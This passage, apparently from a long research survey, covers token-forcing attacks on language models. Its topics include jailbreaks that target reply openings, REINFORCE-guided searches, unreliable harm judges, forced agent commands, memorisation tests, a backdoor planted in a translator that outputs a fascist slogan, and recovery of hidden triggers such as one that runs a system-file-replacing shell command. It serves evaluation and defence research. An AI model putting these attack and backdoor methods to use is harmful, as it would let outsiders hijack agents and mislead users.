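Jiang and Haghtalab tested the idea on GPT-2 with 20 sentences from 2025 *New York Times* articles and 25 strings of random vocabulary items. The news sentences had up to 37 words and the random strings up to 50. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so it can't have memorised the news sentences.

The search optimized one input vector at a time. It started from a vector of zeros and used gradient descent to make the network's output at the first position match the first target vector. It then held that input constant and moved on to the next position. Each position took 200 steps, or about ten seconds, and the method worked for all 45 targets.

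In the demonstration, every output position had its own freely chosen input vector, and the words came from reading all the positions together. GPT-2 never had to continue from a word it had just written, as a chatbot does. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) also describes models that produce several tokens in a single pass, without any change to their weights.

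The theorems also assume that the input vectors can be chosen freely, but someone typing a prompt can only choose from the fixed vectors that belong to tokens. The vector that Brouwer's theorem guarantees may not be one of them. Jiang and Haghtalab write that any output can in principle come from some input, but they also state that the theorems don't directly cover prompts and word-by-word generation. So the proof doesn't show that any particular sentence has a prompt that produces it.

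### What happens when the output goes back in

In an appendix to the same paper, Jiang and Haghtalab consider generation in two steps. The model reads any number of freely chosen vectors and produces an output vector b₁, then reads b₁ as its next input and produces b₂. They prove that some pairs (b₁, b₂) are impossible, whatever the weights and however long the prompt.

The reason is again the residual connection. Each block adds only a limited amount to the vector at a given position, so the final output there is within some distance C of the input. In the second step that input is b₁, so b₂ must be within C of b₁. If b₁ is the zero vector, for example, b₂ can't be longer than C.

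The theorem doesn't show that any pair of words is impossible. A language model normally turns b₁ into a token and then reads the vector for that token, whereas in the theorem b₁ goes straight back into the model. Many different vectors also lead to the same token, so ruling out some pairs of vectors may not rule out any pair of tokens. The limit on Jiang and Haghtalab's results offers little reassurance about real text, though they call it "arguably reassuring". Tarasov and colleagues found single vectors that made Llama-3.1-8B write more than 1,400 chosen tokens on average, with each token going back into the model.

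### Possible is weaker than most probable

Language models normally give every token a probability above zero, so every string has some probability after a given prompt, but some strings are too unlikely to appear in practice. A 16-token string whose tokens each have a probability of one in 50,000 would turn up about once in 10⁷⁵ samples, and greedy decoding would never produce it from that prompt.

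Surjectivity is a stronger property because it lets an attacker choose the final vector. The model scores each token by taking the dot product of this vector and the token's own vector. If a token's vector has a larger dot product with itself than with any other token's vector, the attacker can point the final vector in that direction and lengthen it until the token's probability is as close to one as they like.

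Even then, some tokens can never get the highest score. Suppose each token's vector has two numbers, so it is a point on a page. Three tokens form a triangle and a fourth lies inside it. Whichever direction the final vector points, one of the corner tokens scores higher than the one inside. The inside token still has a probability above zero, but greedy decoding can never choose it. We can therefore prove, without a search, that a target containing it is impossible.

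*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) reports tests of many public language and translation models for tokens that can never be the model's top prediction, whatever the input. Only 13 of the translation models had such tokens, so they explain few failed attacks.

Even when an input exists, Brouwer's theorem gives no method for finding it. Jiang and Haghtalab note that the search could be intractable in the worst case and that gradient descent isn't guaranteed to succeed. They think this offers little protection, because an attacker needs only some targets to be easy to produce. They add that some outputs may require very large or unusual input vectors, which matters for prompts because token vectors can't be made larger.

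### How far can a short prompt reach?

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) treated prompting as a problem in control theory, the study of how to steer a system towards a chosen state. In their setup, the attacker can't change a given piece of text but can add a prompt before it. The model then writes its output after the text, using greedy decoding. The reachable set contains every output that some choice of prompt will produce.

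To measure this, they chose pairs of a text and a target, and counted how many targets they could reach with at most k prompt tokens. They call a model k-ε controllable on those pairs if the share of unreachable targets is at most ε. For example, if ten tokens are enough for 97% of the targets, k is 10 and ε is 0.03.

The experiments tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b on Wikipedia text, with a single token as each target. They used greedy search for prompts of up to three tokens and GCG for prompts of four to ten.

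The easiest target was the token that actually came next in the article. Prompts of up to ten tokens forced it more than 97% of the time on all three models, over 5,000 examples. For the 75 tokens the model considered most likely, the rate was at least 85%. For targets drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking, from the most likely token to the least, the rate was only 46% on Falcon-7b.

Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the targets reached, a token's original rank was almost unrelated to the length of prompt needed. A low initial probability is therefore poor evidence that a token is unreachable.

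A shortage of prompts can't explain the 54% failure rate, because Falcon's vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁸ ten-token prompts for only 65,000 possible targets. The fixed text may have influenced the output too strongly for any of those prompts to work, or GCG may have missed some that do. Because GCG can miss working prompts, all of these success rates are minimums, as Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge. The failure rate fell roughly log-linearly as they allowed longer prompts, but they didn't test whether this continues beyond ten tokens or applies to longer outputs.

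They also proved a limit for a single attention layer. Attention computes a weighted average, so its output at each position of the fixed text is the sum of a part from the prompt and a part from the text itself. To produce a chosen vector, the prompt's part has to cancel anything in the text's part that points in another direction. With k prompt tokens this is impossible if:

D > kγ

D is the size of the unwanted part when the layer reads the fixed text alone. The number γ depends on the fixed text, the layer's weights and the maximum length of the input vectors. Doubling the prompt's length doubles the right-hand side, so fewer outputs are ruled out.

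Suppose the fixed text has a total attention weight of 20 and each prompt token has a weight of at most 2. Ten prompt tokens can take up to half of the attention, and 90 can take up to 90%. A long enough prompt can therefore leave the fixed text with little of the attention.

This limit is compatible with the surjectivity results because Bhargava and colleagues fix part of the input and cap the length of the attacker's vectors, while Jiang and Haghtalab leave all the vectors free. The limit also covers only one attention layer, without the residual connection that carries the input around it, so a complete language model may be able to reach outputs that the single layer can't.

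### Why random strings failed in 2018 but nearly work now

He and Glass couldn't make any of their dialogue models produce any of their 500 random strings, while the searches in *Claudini* came close to making large language models produce random tokens. Length can't explain the difference, because He and Glass allowed 15 input words for targets of at most eight words, which is proportionally more than the 15 tokens *Claudini* allowed for targets of ten. He and Glass also built their strings from the 1,000 most common words, whereas *Claudini* drew on nearly the whole vocabulary.

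Better search algorithms are part of the explanation, since the older methods did much worse even on modern models. But the models also differ in a way that affects whether a trigger exists. Large language models can copy meaningless text from their prompts. The 2018 chatbots learned to reply to messages in support chats and telephone calls, where people have little reason to repeat a jumble of words. Without copying or a similar ability, there may be no input that produces a string such as "always made trash free". The exhaustive test on the letter-by-letter models makes this more plausible, although those models were far smaller.

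Experiments with free input vectors also suggest that models differ in how much random text an attacker can force from them. Kuratov and colleagues could store 65 tokens of random words in one vector for Pythia-160M and 792 for Llama-3.1-8B. Factors other than size also matter, because one vector could store only 128 tokens of book text for Pythia-2.8B but up to 512 for some models with less than half as many parameters.

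He and Glass concluded that sequence-to-sequence models "can't be manipulated arbitrarily". That may well be true of the chatbots they tested, but it isn't true of models that copy. Running a 2026 search on the 2018 chatbots would help separate the effect of the search from that of the model, especially if the new search first found nearly all the ordinary replies that the old one missed.

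## Is a model unsafe if it can be made to say a known harmful sentence?

A model that copies text can almost certainly produce a short threat if someone finds the right prompt. Researchers disagree about whether that makes it unsafe.

### The tester already had the text

A tester learns nothing new about the target text from an exact-output attack, because the tester wrote it down before the search began. Jiang and Haghtalab make this point about their own theorems. They consider the risk for language models moderate, since forcing a known text amounts to having the model repeat it. An attacker can't use the method to extract a stranger's personal details or instructions for a weapon without already having them. Jiang and Haghtalab also point out that the identity function, which returns whatever it receives, can produce every possible output. A model can therefore be easy to steer without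 having dangerous knowledge.

Quoting on request is also normal behaviour, as when people ask chatbots to translate threatening letters or correct the spelling in a film villain's speech. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, describe a similar problem with safety benchmarks that count copying protected text as a failure. Some developers never trained their models to avoid such copying, so their models copy text or code without any attack. A benchmark that counts these cases in its overall score mixes up resistance to attack with what the developers wanted the model to do.

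### Why it can still matter

He and Glass argue that a support agent should never abuse a customer. Their argument is strongest when the person who reads the reply did not write the input that caused it. For example, a user who uploads a picture that someone else has altered did not ask for the threat the model produces.

A known string can also do harm when a person or machine acts on it. The attacker in Bailey and colleagues' experiments already knew the sentence telling users to download a guide, but it becomes dangerous when a trusted chatbot passes it on. Jiang and Haghtalab consider the risk more severe in robotics, because an attacker may know exactly which path would make a drone hit something at a destructive speed.

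They prove that, for a common type of robot controller, almost every sequence of actions has some sequence of observations that produces it. Their limit on two-step text generation does not apply here, because the robot produces each action at the position of a new observation, which the attacker can choose, rather than at the position of its own last output. However, the theorem allows any vector as an observation, and an attacker who plays a video to a real camera has much less freedom.

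Forcing a sentence also shows how much control an attacker has. A single success means little if nearly every short string has a prompt that produces it, but testers can compare how much effort it takes to force a string from different models. This kind of control may not predict other kinds, since AutoDAN is good at jailbreaks but almost never forced an exact string.

Whether a model is unsafe depends on where the sentence goes. It is unsafe if an outsider can make it send a harmful sentence to a user or a harmful command to a program. If the only reader is the person who supplied the text, a successful attack is evidence that the model can be controlled, but not that it is dangerous.

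### Forcing only the opening

Most jailbreak researchers want the model to supply something the attacker doesn't know, so they can't write out the full target. Ideally, they would search for a prompt x that makes any harmful answer likely:

minimise −log Σ_{y ∈ Y} P(y | x)

Here Y, the set of all harmful answers to a request, is far too large to list. Attacks usually target a prefix instead, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. The prefix's probability is easy to compute and equals the total probability of all replies that begin with it, harmful or not.

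A prefix target works because the model chooses each token based on the ones before it, and text that begins by agreeing to help usually goes on to help. Jiang and Haghtalab say that the opening contains no new information, but that forcing it makes a harmful continuation much more likely. They suggest studying how much of an output an attacker must know in advance to get the rest.

Harmless replies can begin with the same words as harmful ones, so a model that produces the chosen opening isn't necessarily unsafe. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) shows a prompt that made the chosen opening over 60% likely on Google's Gemma 1.1. The model wrote the opening and then completed the reply harmlessly.

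*AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) used GCG to search for 20-token suffixes that would make four chat models begin their replies to 50 harmful requests with "Sure, here is". It measured how often the replies were incomplete, meaning that they agreed to help but left out the substance, or unfaithful, meaning that they were off-topic, vague or unrealistic. In one unfaithful reply, a model asked about planting a bomb on a plane gave advice on planting seeds in the luggage compartment and watering them.

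| Model | Harmful answer | Refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful | Harmful answer with a better opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 13.0% | 72.3% | 0% | 14.6% | 24.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.8% | 45.6% | 22.1% | 19.5% | 54.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8% | 48.3% | 16.8% | 18.1% | 45.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.2% | 4.0% | 17.0% | 67.8% | 42.0% |

Llama-2 and Gemma-2 look about equally robust if we only compare the rates of harmful answers. But Llama-2 mostly refused, while Gemma-2 almost always started to comply and then gave a useless answer.

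A better search would not have solved this. Zhu and colleagues wrote the opening into the model's reply themselves and let the model continue, which is equivalent to a perfect attack on the prefix. The refusals disappeared, but incomplete and unfaithful replies remained common. Doubling the suffix to 40 tokens did not help on Gemma-2 either, as the rate of harmful answers fell from 11.2% to 9.5%.

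A fixed opening can also be unnatural for a particular model. Llama-3 tends to begin with "Here" rather than "Sure", and dropping "Sure" from the target lowered the loss and raised the success rate. Zhu and colleagues therefore chose openings for each model and request by two criteria: how often the model continued the opening with a harmful answer, and how likely it was to write the opening at all. These criteria often conflict, because a longer opening makes a harmful answer more likely but is harder to force.

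The last column of the table shows the results with one chosen opening per request. When the search could rewrite the whole prompt instead of adding a suffix, choosing the opening raised success on Llama-3 from 14% to 80%. Using the same automated judge to help choose the openings and to score the final replies could exaggerate the gain, but success also rose when measured with three other judges.

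Zhu and colleagues note that even when the attacks succeeded, none of the models gave materially harmful information that is not already on the internet. With a prefix target, a model can output something the attacker didn't know, but a tester still has to check whether it did.

### Targets in the model's own words

Geisler and colleagues drop the fixed target and search for prompts that raise the average harmfulness of the model's replies. At each step they collect up to four replies to the current prompt, and a judge model gives each a score R between 0 and 1. In its basic form, the search then tries to increase:

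Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄₋ᵢ) log P(yᵢ | x)

R̄₋ᵢ is the average score of the other replies. If three replies score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, their weights are 0.75, −0.30 and −0.45. The search makes the first reply more likely and the other two less likely, then collects new replies and repeats. This is still a form of token forcing, but the targets change with the model's replies. The method is called REINFORCE, after the reinforcement learning algorithm it uses.

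On 200 harmful requests, replacing GCG's fixed opening with this objective raised the success rate from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B, from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B and from 63% to 87% on Gemma 1.1 7B. Much of the gain on Llama 3 came from targeting harmful replies the model had already produced. Random token swaps chosen with the new objective also did much better than ordinary GCG, so in this test the objective mattered more than the gradient. Some successful replies began with a refusal and then answered anyway, so a check for an agreeable opening would miss them.

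The comparison is not entirely fair, because the judge that guided the new GCG search also scored the results. The search could have found prompts that suit that judge in particular, whereas the version with a fixed opening was not guided by it. Geisler and colleagues also tested a second search method, using one judge to guide it and another to score it, which gives better evidence that the improvement is real. The gain from the new objective varied a lot by model: success rose from 54% to 84% on Gemma 1.1 7B, from 57% to 69% on Llama 3, and from 17% to 22% on Llama 2.

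Their abstract also reports an increase from 2% to 50% on a version of Llama 3 with an added defence. The 50% covers only requests for which the attack had already worked on the undefended model. On the full set, the increase was from 2% to 23%.

A fixed target can also make attacks less successful when a language model writes the prompts. In *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026) had attacker models write prompts for GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, and revise them after seeing the replies. The attackers' instructions, adapted from an earlier method, included the target string "Sure, this is how", followed by the goal. Removing that string raised the success rate of one attacker, Granite 3.3 8B, from 81.2% to 98.7% and cut the number of queries it needed by about a third. Four other attackers improved by 0.7 to 8.8 percentage points, but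 they had started at 89% or higher.

Morasso and colleagues think the target string limited the attackers' creativity, and they saw some attackers copy it into their prompts. However, they saw this mostly with Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3 Next, and Kimi's success rate rose by only two points, so copying probably doesn't explain Granite's much larger gain. GPT-OSS 120B also judged its own replies. Its agreement with the one human who checked a sample was 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

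### How often judges are wrong

An exact target needs no judge, because a program can compare two strings and every laboratory will get the same answer. Schwinn and colleagues argue that research on attacks needs more goals that are this easy to measure. Harm is harder to measure because people disagree about what counts as harmful, and many studies judge it with a private company's model, which the company may change. Schwinn and colleagues recommend breaking the problem into smaller parts with clear criteria and testing different kinds of harm separately.

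Studies of judges support their concern. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared several judges' verdicts with human labels on 596 replies. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful. Three general chat models caught between 6% and 65%. For every 100 successful attacks in this collection, the classifier would count about 117 and the most lenient chat model 6 or 7.

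Prefix targets tend to produce replies that are especially hard to judge. Zhu and colleagues labelled 800 replies by hand and found that existing judges put the success rate on Gemma-2 at almost 40%, when the true rate was 10%. The judges never counted a direct refusal as a success, but they often counted incomplete and unfaithful replies. All three judges rated the gardening advice as harmful.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports an audit of four judges on 6,642 replies with human labels, covering five attacks and four models. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. This doesn't mean that they would do as badly on ordinary replies, because the researchers only labelled replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful. That left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the flagged replies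 harmful, or about 22%. (The printed percentages are the wrong way round.)

A judge's errors also accumulate when an attack makes many attempts. One of the attacks in the audit sampled up to 10,000 replies per request and kept the one that a judge rated most harmful. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, it will almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 replies, even if all of them are harmless.

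*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful. If the reported rate is 80% and half the flagged replies are truly harmful, the corrected rate is 40%. This removes false alarms, but accounting for the harmful replies the judge missed also requires dividing by recall, the share of harmful replies it catches. Both precision and recall can vary. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing the style of the replies could raise the share of harmful ones that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. An attacker can also deliberately fool some judges.

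Human labels also depend on how a study defines a harmful reply. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* could count a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. Zhu and colleagues required a realistic answer. The same reply could therefore count as a success in one study but not in the other.

Exact targets also help testers check the attack itself. Schwinn and colleagues describe a sanity check from image classification in which an attacker who can change the picture without limit should always succeed, so a failure means the test is flawed. They say this check is hard to apply to language models because even unrestricted automated attacks often fail. For a short target on a model that copies reliably, the tester can confirm by hand that a working prompt exists. If an automated search then fails to find one, the fault must be in the search.

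Checking for an exact match settles whether the model wrote a string, but it isn't a good measure of harm because the tester still has to decide which strings matter. He and Glass, for example, listed "that's enough" as malicious.

### What a score should state

Researchers often report how many attacks succeed within a fixed number of attempts. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) point out that if ten attempts are allowed, a model that complies on the first and one that complies on the tenth both score 100%. Attempts also differ in how much computation they need, since a GCG step runs the model many times while a ready-made template needs only one reply. Ehghaghi and colleagues propose plotting the success rate against the total number of arithmetic operations, and reporting how many operations it takes to reach 50%.

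By this measure, GCG needed 20 times as much computation on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as on one with 0.5 billion. Most of that difference comes from running a model with 14 times as many parameters. A report should therefore give the number of search steps and candidates as well as the total computation.

It should also name the search method, because which of two models looks safer can depend on it. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. After the training, an attack that rewrites its prompts in plain language succeeded 75% of the time, down from 98%, but GCG succeeded 67% of the time, up from 36%. They ran GCG for only ten steps instead of the usual 500, and a language model judged the replies, so these figures may not hold for longer searches or exact targets.

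Several other settings can change a score substantially:

| Setting to report | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
| Length of the target, and whether the model must stop after it | Cherepanova and Zou's success rate on Vicuna fell from 91% for short targets to below 20% for long ones |
| Number of prompt tokens the attacker controls | With better openings, doubling the suffix to 40 tokens raised Zhu and colleagues' success rate on Llama-3 from 55% to 70% |
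| Decoding rule, number of tries and length of the reply | Geisler and colleagues' success rate on Llama 3 was 66% for replies of 128 tokens and 73% for 512, both with greedy decoding and one try |
| Whether the prompt may contain the target | Copies of the target alone forced over a quarter of Hayase and colleagues' strings |

The rule on copying also changes what the score measures. Reporting success rates for the same targets with and without copying would show how much of the attacker's control comes from the model's ability to repeat text.

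## Which safety tests need an exact target?

A safety test needs an exact target when a small change in wording would change what the output does or proves. A command with one wrong character may not run, and a loose retelling of a novel doesn't show that a model has stored the novel's text. Tests of harmful advice usually don't need an exact target because the same advice can be worded in many ways. Attackers in these tests therefore tend to target only the opening of the reply.

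### Commands that an agent runs

An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out commands the model writes. To delete a calendar entry, for example, the model might write `delete_event(id=4821)`. If it writes "I'll delete event 4821" instead, nothing happens. If it gets a digit wrong, the software reports an error or deletes the wrong entry. An attack succeeds only if the model writes the function's name and every important argument correctly.

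Different strings can have the same effect. Software usually ignores extra spaces and the order of named arguments, and an attacker who wants an agent to email a certain address may not care about the wording of the email. Shilov and colleagues counted any command that carried out the attacker's action, so requiring an exact token match could have lowered their 90% success rate on the InjecAgent tasks but not raised it.

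Meta-SecAlign's "Hacked" answers showed that the model obeyed the injected text. But a one-word target is weaker evidence than the JSON commands forced by AudioHijack or the actions caused by altered screen patches, because a real command is longer and leaves more room for error.

A successful attack shows that an outsider can cause the action, provided that the agent has permission for it and no later check stops it. A failed attack is evidence only about the command tested, because several commands can often delete the same file and the attacker needs just one. Testers should also record malformed commands separately, because an agent that calls the right function with a misspelled argument has still followed the attacker's instruction, and only the typo prevented the harm.

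### Text that a model has memorised

When authors sue over a model's training data, or developers promise to remove a text from a model, someone has to check whether the model has stored that text. The test needs the exact words because a model could retell a famous plot from reviews and summaries alone. Even an exact match doesn't show that the model stored the text, since a model can copy a passage from its prompt.

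Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, deal with copying by looking at the length of the prompt. They define the adversarial compression ratio (ACR) of a text y as:

ACR(y) = |y| / |x*|

Under this definition, a text counts as memorised if the ratio |y|/|x*| is above 1, where |y| is the number of tokens in the text and |x*| is the number in the shortest prompt that makes the model write it under greedy decoding. A 17-token sentence whose shortest prompt has 14 tokens has a ratio of 17/14, or 1.21. A prompt that contains the whole text can't be shorter than the text, so plain copying never counts.

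The search for the shortest prompt starts with five random tokens, which GCG optimizes. If the model then produces the target text, the search repeats with one token fewer, and if it doesn't, with five more. GCG can miss short prompts, so a ratio of target length to prompt length above 1 is firmer evidence than a ratio below 1.

With Pythia-1.4B, 47% of 100 famous quotes had a ratio above 1, and the average ratio was 1.17. The share above 1 was lower for ordinary Wikipedia sentences from the training data. It was zero for news sentences published after training and for 100 strings of random tokens.

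The result for random strings offers little reassurance. By the earlier counting argument, at most about one such string in 50,000 can have a prompt shorter than itself, so a test of 100 was almost certain to find none. The news sentences are a better test because ordinary text is much easier to force.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also had ChatGPT paraphrase the famous quotes. The average ratio fell to 0.68, and the share of ratios above 1 fell to 11%. They take this as a sign that the test detects exact wording. But Pythia had probably never seen most of the paraphrases, so the 11% may be closer to a false alarm rate, unless those paraphrases kept long stretches of the originals.

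The ratio is also useful for checking "unlearning", which is further training meant to remove something a model has learned. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on questions and answers about invented authors, then tried to make it unlearn 5% of them. After 16 steps, the model could no longer complete any of those answers exactly, but short optimised prompts still produced a considerable share of them. The unlearning would have passed a test that only gives the model the beginning of a text.

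*Obliviate* (2025) uses the ratio to support the opposite conclusion. After its treatment, the ratios for the first five sentences of *Harry Potter* fell below 1. These low ratios are weaker evidence because a stronger search might find shorter prompts.

### Short prompts can force unseen text too

The test assumes that a model can't produce a text from a shorter prompt unless it has stored the text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample using Llama 2 13B, which was released in 2023, and a sentence that a basketball player said during the 2026 NBA Finals. The model can't have memorised the sentence, but a 22-token prompt made it produce all 23 tokens, a ratio of output to prompt length of 1.05.

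The counterexample has two weaknesses. Cooper and colleagues accepted a prompt if the target tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.9, whether or not greedy decoding produced the sentence. That guarantees only that the whole 23-token sentence has a probability of at least 0.9²³, or about 0.09. The prompt also contained many of the sentence's words in scrambled order, so it already supplied much of the target.

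Cooper and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the ratio for reused words:

ACR(y) = |y| / (|x*| + λo)

Here o is the number of target tokens that appear in the prompt, and λ is the penalty for each. The basketball sentence's ratio would fall below 1 once λo exceeded 1. A hockey quote they also tested would keep its ratio of 1.21, because its prompt shares no words with it. They have not tested the penalty more widely.

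They had changed the success rule because the original code checked each token with teacher forcing, and in 11 of 16 runs the prompts it marked as successful did not produce the target under greedy decoding. The two checks agree in exact arithmetic, but on a computer their rounding differs slightly. The search stops as soon as every target token scores even slightly higher than the alternatives, so a tiny rounding difference can change one token and then the ones after it. Requiring a clear lead for every token, as a margin loss can, would probably help.

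A simpler memorisation test gives the model the beginning of a passage and checks whether it writes the rest. A similar objection applies, because a model may be able to complete a passage it never saw. To study this, researchers find passages that a model completes word for word, remove every exact copy from the training data, and train again, as *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that the retrained model still completes some of the passages. Its examples include a run of December dates and a list of US presidents, which a model can continue from a pattern or from general knowledge. Cooper and colleagues reply that near-copies may have stayed in the training data, so the model may still have seen almost the same text.

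Their own remedy is to run the same test on comparable text that the model can't have seen. If N comparison texts have been scored, the p-value for a suspect text is:

p = (1 + number of comparison texts that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

With 5,000 comparison texts, of which four score at least as high as the suspect text, p is 5/5,001, or about 0.1%.

Cooper and colleagues made this kind of comparison on OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. The model's next ten tokens matched 7.54% of the older passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, which served as the baseline. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore be ordinary predictability. For 50-token matches, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, so longer matches are rarer but much better evidence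 of memorisation.

The same comparison would improve the compression test. Testers could run the test on new quotes of similar length and style, then use those results to set the threshold instead of always setting it at 1.

Evidence that a model has memorised a text doesn't mean that users will see the text. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later novel by the same author that Llama 3.1 70B can't have seen. By their threshold, the model had memorised 68.5% of the older book, but only 12.3% of the book would reliably come out word for word within 100,000 tries per passage.

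Exact matching can also miss leaks. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a filter that blocked every exact copy of training text (*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, 2022). The model still leaked memorised information in slightly altered form, for example when the prompt changed the style of the text. An exact target is good for proving that a model stored a passage, but not for proving that the passage won't leak.

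### A sentence planted in a translator

The tests so far can succeed with any input of the permitted kind, but a tester who suspects a backdoor needs to find the particular input that triggers it. To plant a backdoor (also called a trojan), someone alters the model's training so that a secret trigger produces a chosen output, while the model behaves normally on all other inputs.

A translation model is the simplest case. In *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models*, Chen, Cheng and Huang (2023) altered about 9,000 of the 4.5 million sentence pairs (0.2%) used to train an English-to-German translator. They replaced "him" or "her" in the English sentence with the surname "Brunson", and replaced the German translation with a fixed slogan praising fascism. The trained model was supposed to output the slogan whenever the name appeared.

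Replacing pronouns alone rarely produced the whole slogan. It worked much better when they added short training examples in which the name came after a random word:

| Position of the name in the test sentence | Pronouns replaced only | With the short examples added |
|---|---|---|
| First word | 39.0% | 99.5% |
| Second word | 31.5% | 88.5% |
| Random position | 19.5% | 46.0% |
| Last word | 16.0% | 28.5% |
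| Wherever it stood in real tweets | 7.0% | 53.3% |

These rates count any output that contains the slogan, so the rates for an exact match could be lower. Planting a single word was easier. With the same share of altered data, a chosen German insult appeared in 93.8% of translations of tweets containing the name. Translation quality on ordinary text hardly changed, so a standard quality test would not have revealed the backdoor.

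A tester who knew the slogan could find this trigger by trying each word in the vocabulary at the start of a sentence. This is impractical when the trigger is a whole sentence.

### Recovering a hidden trigger

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 was a competition on this harder problem. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in Pythia language models, ten for each of 100 target strings. One target was a shell command that replaces a system file, and one of its triggers was an innocent sentence about investing in a technology company. If such a model were operating a command line, typing that sentence could damage the system.

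Entrants received all 100 targets, the triggers for 20 of them, and the model's weights from before and after the triggers were planted. They had to find the triggers for the other 80 targets. The organisers scored how closely the model's output matched the target and how closely the submitted inputs matched the planted triggers. Both scores run from 0 to 1 and use BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words two texts share. The second score compares each planted trigger with the closest submitted input.

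Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, report these scores, and *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the baseline for random guessing:

| Method | Output matches the target | Inputs match the planted triggers |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| GCG, public code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
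| ARCA, public code | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| Random guessing | not given | 0.14 |

The winning team could make the model produce almost every target, but its inputs were hardly closer to the planted triggers than random guesses, which score above zero because short texts often share a few words by chance. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, whose team won one of the tracks, report in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (2024) that they elicited every target on their own computers, yet no entrant scored above 17% on recovering the triggers.

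Each target has many trigger inputs besides the planted ones, and a search stops at whichever it reaches first. Straznickas and colleagues also tried starting GCG at the planted triggers, but it stayed there only about a third of the time. In the other cases, it moved away from the planted trigger to a nearby input that made the target even more likely. In an earlier model from the competition's development phase, GCG stayed at only 5.5% of the planted triggers.

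A more powerful search therefore wouldn't solve the problem, because the token-forcing loss doesn't distinguish a planted trigger from an accidental one. Maloyan and colleagues describe several failed attempts to write a loss that does.

If the worry is that an agent will run the shell command, accidental triggers are dangerous too, and a high success rate is a useful warning. They are distractions when the tester wants to find out what the attacker planted so that an input filter can block it. Producing the target isn't even good evidence of tampering, since GCG can also force chosen strings from untampered models. A tester who has the original model could compare how much search it takes to force the target from that model and from the suspect one.

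Straznickas and colleagues expect detecting tampering to be much easier than recovering the exact trigger. One possible clue is that they found an input for an unrelated target much faster, sometimes in one to three steps, when they started the search at a known planted trigger for another target. They suspect that training linked the planted triggers inside the model, but did not work out how.

Outside a competition, a tester would probably not have the list of targets, any example triggers or the original weights. Recovering the trigger may even be impossible under some cryptographic assumptions, although published constructions of such backdoors cover only toy models. Later work uses the same two scores. A task in *MLRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for AI research agents, involves recovering triggers of up to ten tokens that make a code-writing model produce malicious code.

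The competition also shows how badly a failed search can mislead. The public GCG code scored 0.068 on producing the targets, and the winning team's version of GCG scored 0.987. Straznickas and colleagues credit better settings, which cut the average time per target from 120 seconds to 17, and a loss that concentrates on the least likely target token:

L = (1/ω) log[(1/m) Σₜ exp(ωℓₜ)]

Here ℓₜ is the negative log-probability of target token t, and m is the number of target tokens. When ω is large, L is close to the largest ℓₜ. For the two inputs compared earlier, L would be about 1.20 for input A and 0.60 for input B. Input B, which works under greedy decoding, now gets the lower loss, unlike with the ordinary sum.

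### Outputs too rare to sample

A search can show that a harmful output is possible, but not how often ordinary use would lead to it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study the second problem. They fix a way of generating inputs, D, and estimate:

P = Pr[M(x) = t], with x drawn from D

P is the probability that M(x) = t for a random input x, where M(x) is the model's output under greedy decoding and t is the target, which is a single token in the experiments. If P is one in ten million, a tester who tries 65,536 random inputs will almost certainly find none that produce t. The same is true if P is one in ten billion, so the tester can't distinguish the two probabilities from this result.

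Wu and Hilton used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight sources of random text, such as English words in random order. To find the correct probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs from each source through each model. They then chose targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

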